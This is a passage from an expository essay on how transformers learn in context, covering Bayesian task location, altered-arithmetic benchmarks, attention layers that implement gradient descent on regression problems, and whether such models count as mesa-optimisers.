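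Size doesn't explain much here either. A 7B model and a 32B model lose more than 40 points when given wrong demonstrations, while the two largest models lose fewer than 10. This doesn't directly contradict Wei and colleagues' findings, because flipped labels follow a consistent rule and wrong demonstrations need not. But it looks unsafe to generalise from one family of models to another.

### Prompting as Bayesian inference

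Xie and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed a way to make task location precise. In their model, every training document has a hidden "concept", something like its topic and format, that governs the whole document. To predict the next token well, a language model has to infer the concept from what it has read so far. A prompt full of examples sets off the same inference. If c stands for the possible concepts, or tasks,

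p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | prompt, c) · p(c | prompt)

where the sum runs over all c. The examples affect the answer largely through the second factor, the probability of each task given the prompt. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this is enough for in-context learning. They also produced the effect in small networks that they had trained on artificial documents of this kind.

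To apply the formula to the dishes, suppose that in the training data, 999 out of 1,000 such lists label dishes normally and one reverses the labels, and that 5% of the labels in either kind of list are slips. Each flipped example then multiplies the odds of a reversed list by 0.95/0.05, or 19. The probability of a reversed list is 27% after two flipped examples, 87% after three and 99% after four. With the random labels in the table, two examples favour a normal list and two favour a reversed one, so the odds of a reversed list stay at 1 to 999 and the answer is "sweet".

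The same calculation therefore gives much the same answers when the labels are random, as Min and colleagues observed, and reverses its answers when the labels are flipped, as the large models did. This reversal is task location, even though it looks like learning the reversed labels from four examples, because the reversed task was one of the calculation's two possibilities from the start.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, reach a similar conclusion in a more general setting. They prove that if the training text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a model can pick up one of these tasks efficiently from a prompt, and they conclude that this is more a matter of identifying the task than of learning it. This conclusion depends on the setting, because the proof covers tasks in the mixture and the dispute is largely about tasks outside it.

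The Bayesian account also predicts that examples help more when they rule out competing tasks. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tests this with prompts that pair companies with people or countries with sports. If the intended person is the founder, a company still run by its founder is an ambiguous example, because "chief executive" fits it equally well. With the same number of examples and the same test questions, examples that single out one rule gave higher accuracy than ambiguous ones, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples. This fits the account, but a model that worked out a new rule from scratch would also need examples that rule out the alternatives.

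### Up to 100 examples of unfamiliar tasks

Testing whether models can go beyond tasks they know requires tasks that are unlikely to be in the training data. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) built nine tasks out of strings, mazes and vending machines, often with arbitrary symbols. In one, the model has to decide whether a string contains an even number of zeros, and in another, whether one string is the reverse of another. De Wynter uses a standard from learning theory, by which a system has learned a task if its error stays low on new cases, even when these come from a different distribution than the examples.

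Four models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, received up to 100 examples. Average scores across the models mostly peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than the term "few-shot" suggests. Results varied a lot between similar tasks. The models reached 94% at finding a fixed pattern in a string, but only 61% at checking reversals and 63% at checking routes through a maze, where guessing gives 50%. They reached only 16% at calculating a vending machine's final balance, and more examples hardly helped.

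In one variant, de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words. Accuracy started low, but with enough examples it came close to the accuracy with proper instructions. The models must have got the task from the examples, because the random words didn't describe it. They did worse when the test cases came from a different distribution than the examples, especially when prompted to reason step by step.

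De Wynter also trained simple classifiers from scratch on five of the tasks. On three of these, the best classifier beat the language models' best average: 95% against 80% at counting zeros, 72% against 61% at checking reversals, and 84% against 81% at checking a vending machine's balance. But the classifiers had 2,000 training examples, while the language models had at most 100 in a prompt. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one, which seems fair for these models. The study left out reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. De Wynter expected them to do better but to remain sensitive to changes in the test cases.

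### Arithmetic with altered rules

O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MatheMagic*, tested almost exactly the ability that nostalgebraist had doubted. They took calculations from a well-known set of school mathematics problems and changed the rules of arithmetic. For example, 123 + 10 becomes 138 if every result goes up by 5, or 1,230 if the plus sign means multiplication. They used nine kinds of change, and a random seed picked the details, such as the constant or the digits to swap. The model is told in the prompt that mathematical notation has changed, but it has to work out how from the examples. The table gives accuracy in percent by number of examples.

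| Model | 0 | 8 | 64 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 40.3 | 44.3 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8 | 40.8 | 46.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0 | 29.1 | 34.7 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 16.9 |

Without examples, most models score nearly 20%, because the changed rules sometimes leave the ordinary answer correct. GPT-5's rise from there to 87.2% can't come from recognising ordinary arithmetic, which gives the wrong answer to most of the problems. The doubt raised in 2020 no longer holds, at least for this model.

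This could still be called task location, since negation, other number bases and swapped digits are all familiar operations. GPT-5 may have tried familiar changes until one fitted. But a person would probably solve these problems the same way. If finding a new combination of familiar operations counts as location rather than learning, very little human rule learning would count as learning.

With few examples, Qwen2.5 72B often made the mistake of using ordinary arithmetic. With more examples, it did this less but more often tried to apply the new rule and got it wrong. For swapped or reversed digits, it still often gave the ordinary answer after 512 examples. Extra training on mathematics seems to strengthen this habit. With 64 examples, the standard Qwen2.5 7B scored 34.7%, while the version adapted to mathematics scored 20.4%.

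For most models, inferring the rule was harder than applying it. GPT-4o-mini scored 71.4% when O'Brien and colleagues stated the rule and gave no examples, but only 47.2% when they gave 512 examples and no rule. GPT-5 was the exception, scoring slightly higher with 512 examples than with the stated rule alone (87.2% against 83.7%). It scored 96.4% with both.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the skill by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on prompts of this kind. When they trained it on eight of the changes and tested it on the ninth, it usually improved little or got worse. It lost 25.5 points on swapped digits, and its only clear gain was 31.3 points on negating the result, a very simple change. So training a model on several learning problems doesn't automatically give it a general way to solve new ones, though this was one small model and a narrow set of problems.

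Adding examples doesn't always help on more ordinary tasks either. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests reasoning about dates and clock times. Going from four examples to eight raised Phi-4's accuracy from 41.0% to 46.4% but left Mistral's at about 36%.

### Which algorithm runs inside

Even when a model clearly learns something from its prompt, its answers don't show how. In the dishes prompt with flipped labels, a model could arrive at "savoury" for lemon tart in several ways. It could find the most similar dish, apple crumble, and copy its label, much as an induction head might. It could compute the probability that the list is reversed. It could fit a small classifier to the four examples, perhaps by something like gradient descent. Or it could put the rule into words and apply it.

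*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) includes an exchange with ChatGPT about a made-up rule that turns words into numbers. Given only that "cat" is 10 and "fish" is 25, ChatGPT replied that many rules would fit. After also being given "deer" as 17 and "dog" as 13, it proposed multiplying the number of letters by the alphabet position of the first letter and adding 1. It checked this rule against all four words and correctly gave 9 for "bird". Another run might go differently. ChatGPT's written reasoning in this exchange shows it stating and testing a rule, but not how it came up with the rule.

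To tell such procedures apart, researchers must either test the model on inputs for which the procedures give different answers or examine its activations. Both are much easier in a small transformer trained on a single, fully known family of problems.

### Answers to the four questions

The prompt changes only the model's activations, and the change lasts as long as the examples stay in the context. A reasoning model also writes text, which it then reads the same way it reads the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this helps explain GPT-5's lead. If they are right, part of GPT-5's learning may take place in the text it writes, over many forward passes.

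Outer training produced the update rule. Whoever writes the prompt chooses the examples, but not what the model does with them.

We don't know whether the update lowers some objective. Outer training lowers prediction error, which favors models that use earlier text well. But an induction head only matches and copies, and Bayesian inference only reweights the possible tasks. Neither has to represent an error and search for a way to reduce it. ChatGPT comes closer to such a search when it checks a proposed rule against its examples, but it does this in the text, and the forward pass may not work the same way.

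All these models do in-context learning without test-time training. Task location is enough to explain many of their successes with familiar tasks. GPT-5's results with altered arithmetic come closer to mesa-learning in Demski's sense than anything the bandit agents did, because the model handled many different rules with the same fixed weights. But nine kinds of change to school arithmetic are a narrow test of a general-purpose learning algorithm.

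## Small transformers that solve regression problems in context

Researchers who train small transformers from scratch on a single family of problems have mostly chosen linear regression, because it lets them know all the training data, the best possible answers, and several algorithms that compute those answers. These experiments are the best evidence so far that outer training can produce a learning algorithm.

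### A new function in every prompt

A linear function multiplies each number in its input by a coefficient and adds up the results. With the coefficients (2, 1), the input (1, 1) gives 3. In linear regression, a program estimates the coefficients of an unknown linear function from examples of its inputs and outputs.

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on linear functions of 20 numbers. For each prompt, they picked 20 coefficients and a series of inputs at random, then computed the outputs. The transformer predicted each output from its input and the input-output pairs before it. Outer training reduced the squared error of these predictions over 32 million random functions. The researchers then fixed the weights and tested the model on new functions.

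Without noise, 20 examples are enough to determine 20 coefficients. Least squares, the standard method, picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error on the examples, so its error on new inputs is zero once it has 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always predicting 0 gives an error of 1.

The model can't have done this by memorizing functions from training. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among the 32 million training functions would give an error of about 0.2. They also trained a model on only 10,000 functions, where the best match would give an error of about 0.5, and it did nearly as well as the original. This rules out the simplest form of task location, in which the model picks a stored function from a list. One could still say that the model locates the right function among all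 linear functions, but because there are infinitely many of them, this is the same as estimating the function's coefficients.

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) describes this set-up as a way to learn a learning algorithm from data. The transformer's procedure came from minimising the average error over many prompts, unlike least squares, which people worked out.

The same approach worked for other kinds of function, with a separate transformer trained for each. When only 3 of the 20 coefficients were nonzero, the transformer's error after 10 examples was 0.09, against 0.08 for Lasso, a method designed for such functions. On small decision trees, its error after 100 examples was 0.12, while XGBoost, a popular program for learning trees, had an error of 0.62, or 0.31 with simplified inputs. The transformer had an advantage in this comparison because it had been trained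 on trees of exactly this kind.

### How an attention layer can take a gradient step

These scores show that the transformer learns from its prompt, but they don't show how it learns. One possible method is gradient descent, which a very simple kind of attention can carry out.

Ordinary attention uses softmax to turn the matches between a query and the keys into proportions that add up to 1. Linear attention skips this step and multiplies each value by the dot product of its key and the query, then adds up the results.

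Now take a linear model whose coefficients w all start at zero, and let it take one gradient step on half the squared error, added up over the examples. For an example with input xᵢ and output yᵢ, the slope is (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. With w at zero, this is just −yᵢxᵢ. A step of size s therefore gives the coefficients

w = s Σ yᵢxᵢ

and for a new input x, the model predicts

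w·x = s Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

The right-hand side of the second equation is linear attention, with the inputs xᵢ as keys, the outputs yᵢ as values and x as the query. A layer's weights only have to select these parts of the activations as keys, values and queries, and scale the result by s. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) presents this construction and a more general version that can start from other coefficients.

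As an example, take the two pairs (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 3, the query (0, 1), and a step size of 0.4. The gradient step gives

w = 0.4 × [2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1)] = (2, 1.2)

and the prediction for (0, 1) is 1.2. In the attention layer, the first key has a product of 0 with the query and the second has a product of 1. The output is 0.4 × (2 × 0 + 3 × 1) = 1.2, the same number, although the layer never computes the coefficients. Exact least squares finds (2, 1), which fits both pairs, and predicts 1.

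Additional layers can take more gradient steps. The first layer also predicts each example's output and subtracts the prediction from the actual output. Here it predicts 2 and 3.2, which leaves errors of 0 and −0.2. The second layer uses these errors as its values and adds 0.4 × (−0.2) = −0.08 to the prediction for the new input. The result is 1.12, the same as after a second gradient step. A third layer brings it only to 1.104, so plain gradient descent approaches the right answer slowly in this case.

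Attention can also carry out other algorithms. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) shows how an ordinary transformer could take gradient steps or update an exact solution one example at a time, although the exact update takes more activations. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) adds constructions for Lasso and several other methods, and for choosing between methods according to the prompt.

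A construction like this proves that some setting of the weights would carry out the algorithm. It doesn't show that training finds that setting, or which algorithm a trained model uses, since the same architecture can implement many. *Transformers as Statisticians* claims only to show what transformers can do. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) also points out that a transformer needs very particular weights to implement an algorithm, and that it wasn't clear whether training could find them.

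### Comparing a trained layer with a gradient step

To find out, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random functions of 10 numbers, with 10 examples per prompt. They compared it with a layer whose weights they had set by hand to take one gradient step, after tuning the step size to give the lowest error. They ran several tests:

- On 10,000 new problems, the two layers made almost the same predictions.
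- They also had almost the same sensitivities, meaning how much the prediction changes when each number in the query changes. In a linear model the sensitivities are the coefficients, so both layers had in effect fitted the same model to the prompt.
- When the inputs or coefficients were larger or smaller than in training, both layers got worse by the same amount.
- After a correction for scale, the trained weights looked like the hand-set ones. A layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same error as either.
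- The researchers applied the trained layer up to 50 times in a row, though it had trained for a single use. Without adjustment, both it and gradient descent quickly diverged. With every update scaled down to 75%, the error of both fell steadily.

The third test is more convincing than the first two, because a gradient step tuned for one range of inputs fails in a distinctive way outside it. If we double every input in the example above, the outputs double too and the right answer becomes 2. But the formula multiplies three doubled numbers, so its prediction rises eightfold to 9.6. The trained layer made mistakes of this kind, which a layer that worked out the coefficients properly wouldn't make.

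The fourth test compares the weights directly and leaves little doubt about what this layer computes, though the computation may have more than one correct description. Von Oswald and colleagues note that a single gradient step from zero is also a sum of the outputs, similar to an average, in which examples similar to the query count more. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing. Von Oswald and colleagues prefer to call it gradient descent because smoothing doesn't explain what happens when several layers follow each other.

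A single linear layer can also implement few algorithms other than a gradient step. According to *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023), later work proved that a gradient step achieves the lowest possible training loss for such a layer. It is therefore less surprising that training found this solution than it would be in a larger network.

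### Which algorithm deeper networks use

Networks with several linear attention layers did better than gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them only with a variant they call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each layer to correct for curvature. The squared error is steeper in some directions than in others, and the correction reduces this difference. The same difference is why the third step in the example achieved so little.

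For a network that applied the same layer twice, GD++ needed one extra number, and averaging the weights still worked. For a network with five different layers, the researchers tuned ten numbers, a step size and a correction for each layer. The predictions then matched almost perfectly, but averaging the weights increased the error. The evidence for the deeper network is weaker because of this increase and because a candidate with more adjustable numbers fits more easily.

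Akyürek and colleagues instead trained ordinary transformers with softmax attention on functions of 8 numbers, and compared their predictions with those of textbook methods. A 16-layer model's predictions were close to those of least squares, with a squared difference below 0.01, and much further from those of nearest-neighbour methods or a single gradient step.

The agreement held even when there were too few examples to determine the coefficients. If we know only that (1, 1) gives 3, the coefficients could be (3, 0), (1.5, 1.5) or many others. The convention in least squares is to take the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, here (1.5, 1.5), and the transformer's predictions matched that solution. This is also a sensible guess, because the coefficients in training were scattered around zero. When the researchers added noise to the outputs, the model behaved like ridge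 regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty that fitted best was the one derived from Bayes' rule for that amount of noise.

Models with a single layer came closest to one gradient step, though it wasn't a good match. Those with 2 to 4 layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with 8 or more to ordinary least squares. Transformers therefore don't all use the same algorithm for linear regression, and even the best match on a list of candidates may not be the algorithm a model uses.

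It is also impossible to tell from predictions alone which algorithm a model uses when several reach the same answer. A model that agrees with least squares could have solved the equations directly or taken many small steps. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* argues that transformers use a second-order method rather than gradient descent. Second-order methods use the curvature of the error to choose each step. In the two-pair example, a full step of one such method, Newton's method, goes straight to (2, 1). But GD++ also corrects for curvature, so the disagreement is partly about how much a method can correct for it and still count as gradient descent.

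To see the intermediate steps, Akyürek and colleagues used probes, which are small networks trained to read a particular quantity from another network's activations. On functions of 4 numbers, they looked for the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ, which is (5, 3) in the example above, and for the least-squares coefficients. The sum became readable around layer 7 and the coefficients around layer 12, as expected, because both gradient descent and direct solution use the sum to compute the coefficients. The probes were significantly worse at recovering the sum from a control transformer, which was trained on a single fixed function and so had nothing to learn from its prompt.

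The paper describes these results as preliminary. Linear probes worked less well than nonlinear ones, so the network doesn't store the quantities in the simple form that the constructions use. The probes also can't show that the network uses the quantities they find. Testing that would have required changing the stored coefficients and checking whether the prediction changed too.

### Training on next-token prediction

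In all these experiments, the researchers trained the transformers explicitly to solve regression problems from examples. In their 2023 paper on mesa-optimisation, von Oswald and colleagues instead trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. Each item was a list of numbers, which they generated by multiplying the previous list by a matrix and adding noise. They used the same matrix throughout a sequence and a new one for each sequence.

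The task still requires learning from context, because predicting the next list well means estimating the matrix from the earlier ones. The training objective doesn't specify which items form the examples, so the network has to pair each list, as an input, with the one that follows it, as the output.

The first layer of trained networks copied each item into the next position. A linear probe could recover the previous item almost perfectly from this layer's output at one position. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that this is also the first step of an induction head. In their account, however, the later layers fit a linear model to the input-output pairs instead of copying what followed a similar item, as an induction head does.

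They tested this account on networks of increasing complexity. When the items were already paired, a single layer of linear attention learned almost exactly one gradient step. In a six-layer version, the trained weights were so regular that 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 weights in each attention head. Averaging the compressed and original weights hardly affected the error. Because the compressed formula was still hard to interpret as a specific algorithm, the researchers used probes to study the activations. They found that both the next item and a curvature-corrected version of the current one became easier to decode with each layer, so the network seemed to improve its prediction and its correction for curvature at the same time.

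For ordinary transformers, the researchers replaced one softmax attention layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. When the items were long enough lists, this made little difference from the second layer on. That is hard to explain if the transformer copies from the most similar item, because copying relies on softmax to single out one match. Copying also gets worse as the lists get longer, while fitting a linear model hardly does. The error of a 7-layer transformer fell with sequence length almost exactly as it did for 7 steps of an algorithm the researchers had constructed. The match is more convincing because they had tuned the algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the transformer.

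The account also explains why the prediction error first rose when the researchers gave these transformers regression examples in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂. The error then fell with more examples, although the models had never trained on regression. The first layer pairs all neighbouring items, so it also forms meaningless pairs, such as y₁ as an input with x₂ as its output. Least squares on the same wrong pairs showed the same initial rise, and the transformer did considerably better once a specially tuned token separated the examples.

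The paper's claims have become narrower over time. The abstract of the first version, which von Oswald and colleagues also used for a workshop in 2024, suggested that transformers perform so well because of "an architectural bias towards mesa-optimization". The abstract of the October 2024 revision omits this general explanation and describes a series of transformers trained on synthetic sequences. It still says that the findings "explain in-context learning as a product of autoregressive loss minimization", which sounds broader than the evidence, but the main text limits this to the settings studied and calls the result a toy model. Neither version supports the claim that transformers in general are mesa-optimisers, since the first offered its broader idea only as a hypothesis. Separate evidence is needed to determine whether the result extends to large language models.

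### Are these models mesa-optimisers?

*Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a forum post about the 2022 results, quotes the commenter davidad, who called them "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Others in the discussion disagreed, for two different reasons.

One objection was that much of the worry about optimisers concerns systems that evaluate the real-world consequences of their outputs and might therefore seek power. A transformer that reduces a squared error does neither. The reply was that the 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues doesn't require either. If optimisers had to seek power, the gradient descent that trains the network wouldn't be an optimiser.

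The other objection accepted the definition but argued that these transformers don't meet it, because it requires an explicitly represented objective and they have none. Some programs can take the gradient of any function we give them, but these transformers contain only a fixed formula that happens to equal the gradient step for one function, so nobody could redirect them to a different error measure. The commenter argued that if this is enough to make something an optimiser, then every program is one, since we can always invent a function that is highest when the program does what it does.

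In the two-pair example, redirecting the layer could mean making it reduce the absolute error instead of the squared error. The gradient step would then depend only on whether each output is above or below its prediction, not on how far. Starting from zero with the same step size, this step gives the coefficients (0.8, 0.4) and predicts 0.4. If we change the second output from 3 to 30, this prediction stays at 0.4, while the attention layer's prediction rises from 1.2 to 12. The layer's output is always proportional to the example outputs, so no choice of examples can make it follow the absolute-error rule.

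A defender of the label found the idea of a redirectable search reasonable but suspected that it has no sharp boundary. The defender asked whether a transformer would qualify if some prompts made it reduce the squared error and others the absolute error, or if changing one number inside the network had the same effect.

The second objection seems right for a single attention layer, which neither computes the total error nor compares possible coefficients. Deeper networks come closer because their predictions improve from layer to layer, but the probes found estimates and corrected inputs rather than a score. These transformers have therefore learned an optimisation algorithm for one objective, but they are mesa-optimisers in the 2019 sense only if "explicitly represented" is read loosely.

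### Unusual inputs and manipulated examples

If a transformer carried out least squares, the scale of the numbers wouldn't matter. Garg and colleagues tested this by multiplying either the coefficients or the inputs by a constant. The table gives the error after 40 examples, when least squares has zero error.

| Factor | Coefficients scaled | Inputs scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
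| 1 (as in training) | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

The model predicts fairly well when the coefficients are unusual but badly when the inputs are very large or small. It also stopped improving after about 10 examples when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others. It did well in other tests, including one where the example inputs all shared a random pattern of positive and negative signs and the query usually had a different pattern. Its error there was only 0.004 after 40 examples. The model has therefore learned something close to least squares for inputs like those in training, but not least squares itself.

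*Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) proves that some changes in the input distribution are harmless. It considers a transformer that applies the same linear attention layer L times and has the lowest possible training loss. If the variance of the new inputs is between ζ and 2 − ζ times the training variance in every direction, the bound on the squared error shrinks roughly like (1 − ζ)²ᴸ, apart from a correction term. With ζ = 0.5 and five passes, this factor is about 0.001. Doubling every input value quadruples the variance, which is outside the range the guarantee covers.

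A harder test is to prompt the model with a kind of function that never appeared in its training. Earlier studies had found that a transformer trained on several kinds of function can recognise which kind a prompt contains and apply a suitable method. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) reports the same selection when the kind of function is new. If so, the model falls back on a method it already has instead of devising a new one. This resembles task location, except that the model locates an algorithm, which then learns from the examples in the prompt.

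*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) studies attacks that change examples in the prompt to make the model give an answer the attacker chose. Neither single linear attention layers nor larger transformers with softmax were robust to these attacks by default. Training the larger models on manipulated prompts made them more robust, even to attacks that changed more examples than those used in training.

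Ordinary least squares has this weakness too, so the weakness doesn't show that the models lack a learning algorithm. Suppose an attacker wants the answer for (0, 1) to be 10 and can change only the second output in the two-pair example. A single gradient step gives 10 if the attacker changes that output from 3 to 25, since 0.4 × 25 = 10. Least squares gives 10 with a smaller change, from 3 to 12, because the fitted coefficients become (2, 10). Each attack misses the target when used on the other method, since least squares gives 23 with an output of 25, and the gradient step gives only 4.8 with an output of 12.

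Attacks can therefore help to identify algorithms. In the same study, they transferred easily between small transformers, but poorly between larger ones that differed only in their random seed. This suggests that the larger models had learned different algorithms. If so, we may learn little about one trained network by reverse-engineering another. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) extends the theory of robust training from regression to classification, again for linear attention.

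### Answers to the four questions

Only the activations change in response to the prompt. In the attention construction, each layer updates the current prediction and the remaining error on each example. The regression coefficients are only implicit, although probes could recover them in larger trained transformers.

Outer training produced the update rule. The researchers wrote down gradient steps and other algorithms for comparison, but didn't build them into the trained networks. They did choose the family of problems and the architecture, which in the single-layer case largely determined the rule that training produced.

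The objective is clearer here than for the bandit agents or GPT-3. In the single linear layer, the update is a gradient step on the squared error over the examples in the prompt. Deeper networks also appear to reduce this error, though their method is less certain. The network reduces the error without representing it as a goal.

The changes last for one forward pass, and a new prompt starts again from the same fixed weights.

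These models learn in context without changing their weights, so they are not doing test-time training. Yet a program that fitted a linear model to the prompt with one gradient step would give the same answers as the trained attention layer. A programmer would write that program's learning rule, whereas outer training has clearly produced the learning algorithm in these models, which fits the first part of Demski's definition of a mesa-learner. But the algorithm is hardly general-purpose, since it learns linear functions well only when the inputs resemble those in training.

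## Whether large language models run gradient descent on their prompts

In the regression experiments, at least the simplest transformers learned to take a gradient step on the examples in their prompts, but those models had trained only on regression problems. There is only weak evidence for the claim, made in several papers, that language models trained on text also run gradient descent when they read a prompt. Part of that evidence is algebra that applies to any transformer, trained or not, and the measured similarities between prompting and fine-tuning are low.

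### Attention as a weight update

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes in-context learning in ordinary pretrained language models as implicit fine-tuning, in which the forward pass produces something like gradients from the examples and attention applies them to the model.

Their argument starts with a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. Gradient descent changes this matrix by adding outer products. The outer product of two lists of numbers is a matrix that contains every product of a number from the first list and a number from the second. For (0, 1) and (1, 0), it has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Each training example adds the outer product of an error signal eᵢ and the input xᵢ, so for a new input x the trained layer gives

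(W + ΔW)x = Wx + Σ eᵢ(xᵢ·x)

The sum on the right is linear attention, with the errors as values and the inputs as keys. This generalizes the regression equation in the previous section.

Dai and colleagues then run the argument in reverse. They leave out the softmax in a language model's attention, which splits the result into two sums, one over the tokens of the question and one over the tokens of the examples. The first is what the layer would compute without any examples, and they write it as a matrix W₀ applied to the query q. The second then looks like a change to that matrix:

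W₀q + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q) = (W₀ + ΔW)q

Here ΔW is the sum of the outer products of the values vᵢ and the keys kᵢ. Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients".

In the first equation, however, each eᵢ comes from a loss and points in a direction that reduces it, while in the second, vᵢ is whatever the layer's weights produce from a token. A head that only copies an earlier word also has keys and values, so it has a ΔW by the same definition, although it computes no error. To show that attention performs gradient descent, one would have to find that the values behave like the errors of some loss, and the algebra can't establish that. Dai and colleagues also grant that real attention, with its softmax, may work in a more complex way.

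### Similarity to fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues therefore compared prompting with real fine-tuning on six classification tasks, using up to 32 examples per task and two GPT-style models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. The fine-tuning was unusual because they designed it to resemble in-context learning. It changed only the matrices that produce keys and values, and it took one step per example, in the same order as in the prompt.

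They list four properties that in-context learning and fine-tuning share: both perform gradient descent, use the same examples, take them in the same order, and act on attention. The first is the claim they were testing, and the other three largely follow from how they set up the fine-tuning.

The measurements are more informative. Two of the four use the cosine between two lists of numbers, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

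| Measure (average over six tasks) | 1.3B | 2.7B | Comparison value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that the prompt also makes | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| Cosine between the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Cosine between attention weights on the question | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random weights |

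The first measure takes the questions that the model gets wrong without examples but right after fine-tuning, and counts how many it also gets right with the prompt. On SST2, a sentiment task, the smaller model's accuracy was 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the prompt. A method that gets nearly every question right will also get right most of the few that another method corrects, even if the two work differently. The gap in accuracy also suggests that prompting did a lot that fine-tuning did not.

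The cosines are clearly above chance, but a random change is a very weak baseline. Random changes usually make a model worse, whereas fine-tuning and prompting both improve it at the same task, so their effects may well have something in common. If prompting carried out this fine-tuning, the cosine should be close to 1, as it was between the trained regression layer and the hand-set gradient step.

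Dai and colleagues also tested whether attention benefits from momentum, which carries over part of the earlier steps and often improves gradient descent. They added a similar term to attention, a running average of past values, and trained two models with 350 million weights from scratch, one with the term and one without. The term raised average accuracy on six tasks with examples in the prompt from 51.9% to 54.7%. But they point out that it also makes the model favour recent tokens, which was already known to help language models. The gain is therefore weak evidence that language models run gradient descent on their prompts.

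### Untrained models score as high

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the 1.3B model and found a problem in the cosine similarity for attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled each output to length 1 before computing the changes, which can make unrelated changes look similar.

Suppose the output without examples is z, with length 1. Fine-tuning adds a random vector r to it, and prompting adds a random vector r′. Both vectors have squared length 3 and are unrelated to each other and to z. Both new outputs then have length 2, so scaling them to length 1 halves them. The changes from z are (r − z)/2 and (r′ − z)/2. Both contain −z/2, which gives them a cosine of 1/4, more than either average in the table. When Deutch and colleagues left out the scaling, their average fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

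They also ran the comparison on models with random weights. Such a model can't learn from its prompt, so any similarity it shows can't come from a learning algorithm acquired in training. The table gives their corrected measures, which compare changes in attention outputs and in attention weights.

| Task | Outputs, trained | Outputs, untrained | Weights, trained | Weights, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
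| SST2 (sentiment) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 (sentiment, five labels) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR (reviews) | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj (objective or subjective) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB (inference) | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

For attention outputs, the untrained model scores about as well as the trained one, which removes most of the support this measure seemed to give to the gradient descent claim. For attention weights, the trained model scores clearly higher on SST5 and Subj, so training does make prompting and fine-tuning more alike on some tasks. The higher scores don't show that the model runs gradient descent, but the untrained model doesn't account for them.

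Deutch and colleagues also raise a more basic objection, about the order in which layers receive information. In a forward pass, a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Fine-tuning computes the error at the end of the network and passes it back, so the update to an early layer depends on all the later ones. During a forward pass, an early layer therefore lacks the information it would need to reproduce its own fine-tuning update.

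Deutch and colleagues tried a version of gradient descent without this problem. It makes each layer predict the next word directly and uses the loss of that prediction to update only that layer. On average, this version resembled prompting more closely. Cosine similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for changes in attention outputs, and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention weights. These similarities are still low, and the researchers caution that the larger updates in this version may account for some of the increase.

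"Gradient descent" means different things in this literature. Von Oswald and colleagues describe a transformer fitting a small linear model whose coefficients are implicit in its activations, whereas in Dai and colleagues' account, gradient descent updates the transformer's own weights. The layer-order objection therefore applies only to Dai and colleagues' account, and the regression experiments are not evidence for that account.

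### The order of the examples

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish what a transformer could do from what training on ordinary text produces. They think the regression work is evidence only about what a transformer could do.

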